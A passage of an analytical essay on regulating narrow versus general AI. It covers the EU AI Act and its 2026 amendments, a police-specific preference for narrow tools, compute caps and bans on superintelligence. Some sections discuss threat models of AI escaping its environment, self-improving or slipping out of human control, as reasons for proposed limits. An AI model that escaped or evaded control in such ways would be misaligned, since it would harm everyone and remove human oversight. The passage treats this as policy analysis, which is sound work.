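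Microsoft can also specialise because it has access to another company's general model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was content to be three to six months behind the best models if Microsoft used only 5% to 20% as much computing power for training. Clubic notes that an agreement with OpenAI gives Microsoft royalty-free access to a leading model until 2032. Microsoft also sells other developers' general models, and in November it announced that it would offer OpenAI's GPT-6.2, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026). So even the best-known corporate supporter of domain-specific AI uses it alongside general models, which is less than C4 requires.

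### Who can build and who depends on whom

Narrow systems compete best in jobs that involve relatively few disputes about values, such as predicting the weather or transcribing speech. A school tutor, a hospice assistant or a legal adviser constantly has to handle such disputes in ordinary language, where general models are strongest. Te Hiku Media could build its own speech recogniser, but a Māori-speaking adviser on family disputes would have been much harder to train from scratch. Risk scores are the main exception, because they involve many value choices but a school district that wants its own model can probably afford one.

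For tasks that involve ordinary language, most communities will start from a model trained by a large company. Microsoft lets customers adjust the weights of some of its models using records of their own work, and Suleyman says the result stays under their control. This is better than renting a shared model, although the customer still inherits the original model's values. It suits organisations with plenty of records and a technical staff, such as McKinsey, better than small ones such as a village library.

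Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, has a stronger position. It is developing a medical model with Microsoft and will own the result. Mayo provides clinical expertise and patient records with identifying details removed, and Microsoft provides the underlying AI. Few other hospitals have enough data to bargain for such terms. Microsoft plans to offer the finished model to other organisations. A small rural hospital that buys it may get Mayo's judgements about when to stop treating a dying patient, which may be excellent but which the rural hospital's patients will have had no part in making.

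Users also depend on whoever chooses among the models. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can automatically route a request to one of the company's own models or to one from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Nadella says most users rely on this automatic selection. A woman who asks whether her father should move into a care home could get advice from a different company's model each week without having chosen any of them. Copilot stores users' working context and memory separately from the models, so they can change models without starting again. Switching to another assistant might be harder because Copilot holds that context and memory.

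In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). A consultation gives outsiders a chance to influence the rules, but it gives them procedural pluralism only if they also have some power over the final version. Customers who have no alternative supplier have little bargaining power.

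## Whether law should regulate the purpose or the model

Customers with little bargaining power may need the law to protect them. Lawmakers can regulate a system's purpose, whatever model it runs on, or regulate the model itself across all its uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this choice as the key debate in policy on the most advanced AI.

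A rule about purpose might require anyone who sells software for ranking job applicants to test it for discrimination. Such a rule suits narrow systems, because the seller knows the task in advance and an inspector can count the mistakes. It also leaves developers free to experiment with models, which is why its supporters think it protects innovation. A rule about models might require developers to test every very large model for hacking skills before releasing it. It can apply before anybody knows how people will use the model, so it covers dangers that a seller would not mention in a product description. But regulators have to guess which models are dangerous, and they may burden harmless ones.

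### How the EU AI Act uses both

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both purposes and models. Its rules on purpose are based on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The listed purposes include selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit and assessing how likely someone is to reoffend. A tool like COMPAS would therefore probably be high-risk, even if it could do nothing else.

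An exception covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a "narrow procedural task". Software that puts applications into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not. Being narrow therefore helps a system qualify only when its task is also minor. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

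General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act defines them as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer sells them. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic calculation. For language models, a common estimate of the total is

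$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If more than 10²⁵ FLOP were used to train it, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", regardless of what customers do with it. The provider must also test such a model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The model in the example falls just short of this threshold, but would exceed it if it were trained on 20 trillion tokens.

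### A hiring tool on a rented model

Suppose a software firm rents a general model, builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to a supermarket chain. The Act divides the duties among three companies:

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to the software firm |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, make human oversight possible and certify that the tool complies |
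| Supermarket chain | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it |

A rejected applicant can also ask the supermarket to explain what part the tool played in the decision.

The software firm has the heaviest duties, although it may know little about the model. It can measure whether the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but it can't inspect the text from which the model learned. If the firm writes instructions for the model but doesn't train it, the Act's rules on data quality arguably cover only the data it uses for testing. If it trains the model further, it may also become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original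 model, which few customers could afford.

The purpose of a system can also change after its sale. A supermarket manager might paste 200 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best ten. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the supermarket would probably become its provider legally and take on all the software firm's duties. This rule is a good answer to function creep in principle, because it makes whoever introduces the new use responsible. But the manager has probably never heard of the rule, and a regulator would have trouble finding out what he did.

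### Dates and powers after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
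|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk purposes in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can therefore fine the developer of a general model more than a year before the special duties for hiring tools begin. An applicant whom a tool rejects in early 2027 has to rely on older laws about discrimination and data protection. Even after those duties begin, companies can keep selling a tool they put on the market earlier without meeting the new requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

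The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If the developer sold its own hiring tool, it would answer to the AI Office, but the independent software firm and the supermarket answer to national authorities. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding, impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

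One amendment makes the law rely more heavily on purpose. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that only shortens waiting times does not, even if it uses the same camera and model.

Another amendment bans the sale of systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, and also any system from which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider of a general image model therefore can't avoid the ban by advertising the model for another purpose. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National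 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Rules of this kind suit general models well because the regulator names the harmful output and doesn't have to predict every use.

None of these rules gives a company much reason to choose a narrow model. A firm that trains its own small hiring model has the same high-risk duties as one that rents a general model, and it can't leave any of the documentation to a supplier.

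### A preference for narrow tools in policing

Relins and Birks want rules that do favour narrow models, at least in British policing. They make four recommendations, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Policies should treat narrow and general-purpose AI separately. A tool built on a general model counts as general even if it does one task. If a general model performs any step in a longer process, such as extracting names from a report, the whole process counts as general.
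2. Police should prefer a narrow tool wherever one would solve the problem and they have the data and skills to build it. If they choose a general model, they should record why they need it.
3. Police should stop using general-purpose AI in their operations until researchers have methods for testing it on particular police tasks, and enough results to show how it behaves.
4. An independent body should produce this evidence, decide when it is sufficient and publish its methods. It should be able to suspend its approval when a developer changes a model.

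Under these rules, police could keep using face matching and risk scores, and researchers could test general models outside live operations. Officers could not use a chatbot to summarise incident reports, even for routine paperwork. Relins and Birks distrust the usual distinction between high-stakes and low-stakes uses, on which Annex III depends, because a supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine summary to decide whether a child is in danger.

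This is a serious objection to any list of high-risk purposes, since the provider may not know where a summary will end up. But the first recommendation goes too far in some cases. If a general model only extracts dates from reports, for example, the police can measure its error rate much as they would a narrow tool's. The pause would also leave officers spending time on paperwork that general models could shorten, a major part of their work and a drawback that Relins and Birks accept.

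### The Statement on Superintelligence

Other proposals concern much more powerful systems. On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only with broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and with "strong public buy-in" (full wording in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

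The Statement would not restrict any other AI, including today's general models. Several signatories want developers to concentrate on controllable tools for particular problems, such as curing diseases. The limit depends on capability, which fits the danger the signatories fear, but the Statement includes no test for capability. Developers can't measure a model's capabilities until after training it, when the prohibited system may already exist. One draft treaty, in *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, deals with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits on development without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

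The signatories disagree about what they have requested. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the request as only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as a call for a global ban. Until somebody meets both conditions, the effect on a developer would be the same under either description.

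### Limits on compute and stricter liability

Anthony Aguirre, who thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, proposes more detailed rules in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). They have four parts:

- Developers would report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The second figure is about what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do.
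- Governments would forbid totals above 10²⁷ FLOP and speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.
- Companies would be strictly liable for harm from a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable. A victim would not have to prove carelessness and could claim against any of the companies responsible. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges.
- Developers would need licences, with requirements that range from simple notification to proof of safety before development begins.

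A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A self-driving car would remain under existing car regulations, while the maker of an equally autonomous and highly intelligent general agent could be sued for any harm it caused. The difference in liability would give companies a financial reason to prefer narrow systems. It would also make developers pay for some of the risk that customers ignore when they choose the cheapest product.

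The compute limits are easier to enforce than limits on ability, because only a few companies design and manufacture the necessary chips, and the chips could report their location or block their own use in large groups. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If all AI improved at that rate, in five years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what takes almost 10²⁹ today. The appendices to Keep the Future Human would therefore let an international agency lower the limit, though a lower limit would also affect a larger number of ordinary computer users.

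*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more on banning particular abilities. It aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then to build stable international oversight, and finally to develop AI that people can control. It would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, AI whose behaviour its developers can't bound, and AI with superhuman general intelligence. Aguirre, who also endorses the plan, says it would send all of the most advanced development through a single international body.

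ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes national licences for advanced AI. Before running an AI, a company would have to show that the AI will not use forbidden abilities, such as hacking. This should be easy for a route planner, which has no such abilities, but perhaps impossible for a leading general model. A narrow system that only finds security flaws might also be illegal, depending on how a law defined hacking.

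*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter limit on compute to show what the prohibition in the Statement could look like. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two downloadable models from 2025 that each took about four or five times the new limit. The agreement would also forbid groups of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000) outside monitored sites, and would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other means.

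### Two hard cases

Two products show how much a rule's coverage depends on the criterion it uses. The first is ESM3, a specialised model that generates protein sequences and structures. EvolutionaryScale built it in 2024 and reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. The second is the tenancy adviser, assuming it runs on a leading general model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rules | What the line depends on | ESM3 | Tenancy adviser |
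|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose of the system; generality and compute of the model | Few duties: no purpose in Annex III, and probably not a general-purpose model | Many duties for the model's developer, few for the adviser's provider |
| Relins and Birks (policing only) | Type of model | Allowed, if police had a use for it | Police could not use it during the pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Capability | Allowed | Allowed unless the model is superintelligent |
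| Keep the Future Human | Compute, autonomy, generality and intelligence | Below the reporting threshold, and narrow | Developer reports the model; lighter liability if the adviser is shown to be passive |
| *A Narrow Path* | Particular abilities and general intelligence | Probably allowed | Depends on what the model can do |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute | Just over the limit, so nobody could train another without an exception | Allowed if the model already exists |

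Most of these rules handle the biology model badly. A model that could help someone design a virus may be narrow, do exactly what its maker advertises and need far less compute than a chatbot. Scher and colleagues' proposed limit would stop a new ESM3, but only because of its size. A smaller model with more dangerous training data could go ahead, with monitoring if its training took more than 10²² FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make large developers responsible instead of regulating particular models or uses. That would cover a big company's chatbot but might miss a small firm's biology model.

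It is better to write a separate rule for a dangerous subject. Aguirre suggests in a note that an expert virology system should face stricter licensing even if it is narrow and passive. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, took a similar approach. It set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

Regulating a housing charity's tenancy adviser only by its purpose would not require anyone to test the underlying model's hacking skills, while regulating it only by its model would treat it the same as an agent with access to a bank account. The sensible solution is to divide responsibility, as the EU does, so that the developer is responsible for the model's general abilities and the charity for the adviser's advice. This works less well for models that people can download. Aguirre argues that regulators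 should assume somebody will remove any safeguard that can be removed. On that assumption, the adviser's filters should not be a reason to regulate its developer more lightly.

### A worldwide limit as a value choice

A pluralist might object that a worldwide limit on general AI is itself a value choice, imposed on people who disagree about which risks are worth taking. Suppose a country with few doctors wants to train a more powerful general model because it expects better medicine, and most of its citizens accept the danger. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would make it wait, possibly for decades. An executive council that begins with the United States and China would govern the agreement, and countries that refused to join could face economic sanctions. The citizens would be subject to someone else's values, as they can be with an AI system, because they would not have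 chosen the limit and could not readily change or leave it. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI and creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present AI race creates a greater risk.

Supporters of a limit reply that building a superintelligence also makes a choice for everyone. If it escaped human control, people in every country might suffer, including those who had voted against building it. Aguirre complains that the developers have never asked humanity whether this is acceptable. Quakers with a pacifist chatbot don't need their neighbours' permission, because the neighbours can ignore it, but nobody could ignore an escaped superintelligence. Governments can also lift a limit later, whereas people might never recover from a loss of control. Lifting the limit would still come too late for patients who had died waiting for a cure.

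The greater the danger, the better this reply justifies a limit. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. If they are right, a global limit would place a heavy burden on everyone and provide little protection.

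The reply also applies only to dangers that spread to outsiders. A town that dislikes the values of a general-purpose tutor can replace it or keep it out of its schools, and has no need to stop people elsewhere from using it. The imposition claim is therefore a much weaker reason for a worldwide limit than the control claim.

The evidence that the public wants a limit comes from a Future of Life Institute poll that covered only the United States. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still favour the race. The poll didn't measure opinion in other countries, such as Nigeria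 or Indonesia, and the Statement doesn't specify whose support would count as "strong public buy-in".

A pluralist who accepts a limit could still ask for more countries to share authority over it. Scher and colleagues would let the council expand, mainly to states with significant power or influence over AI development, but they want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. A council with 100 members would represent more of the people subject to the limit, but it might take years to lower the threshold after better training methods had made 10²⁴ FLOP enough to train a dangerous model.
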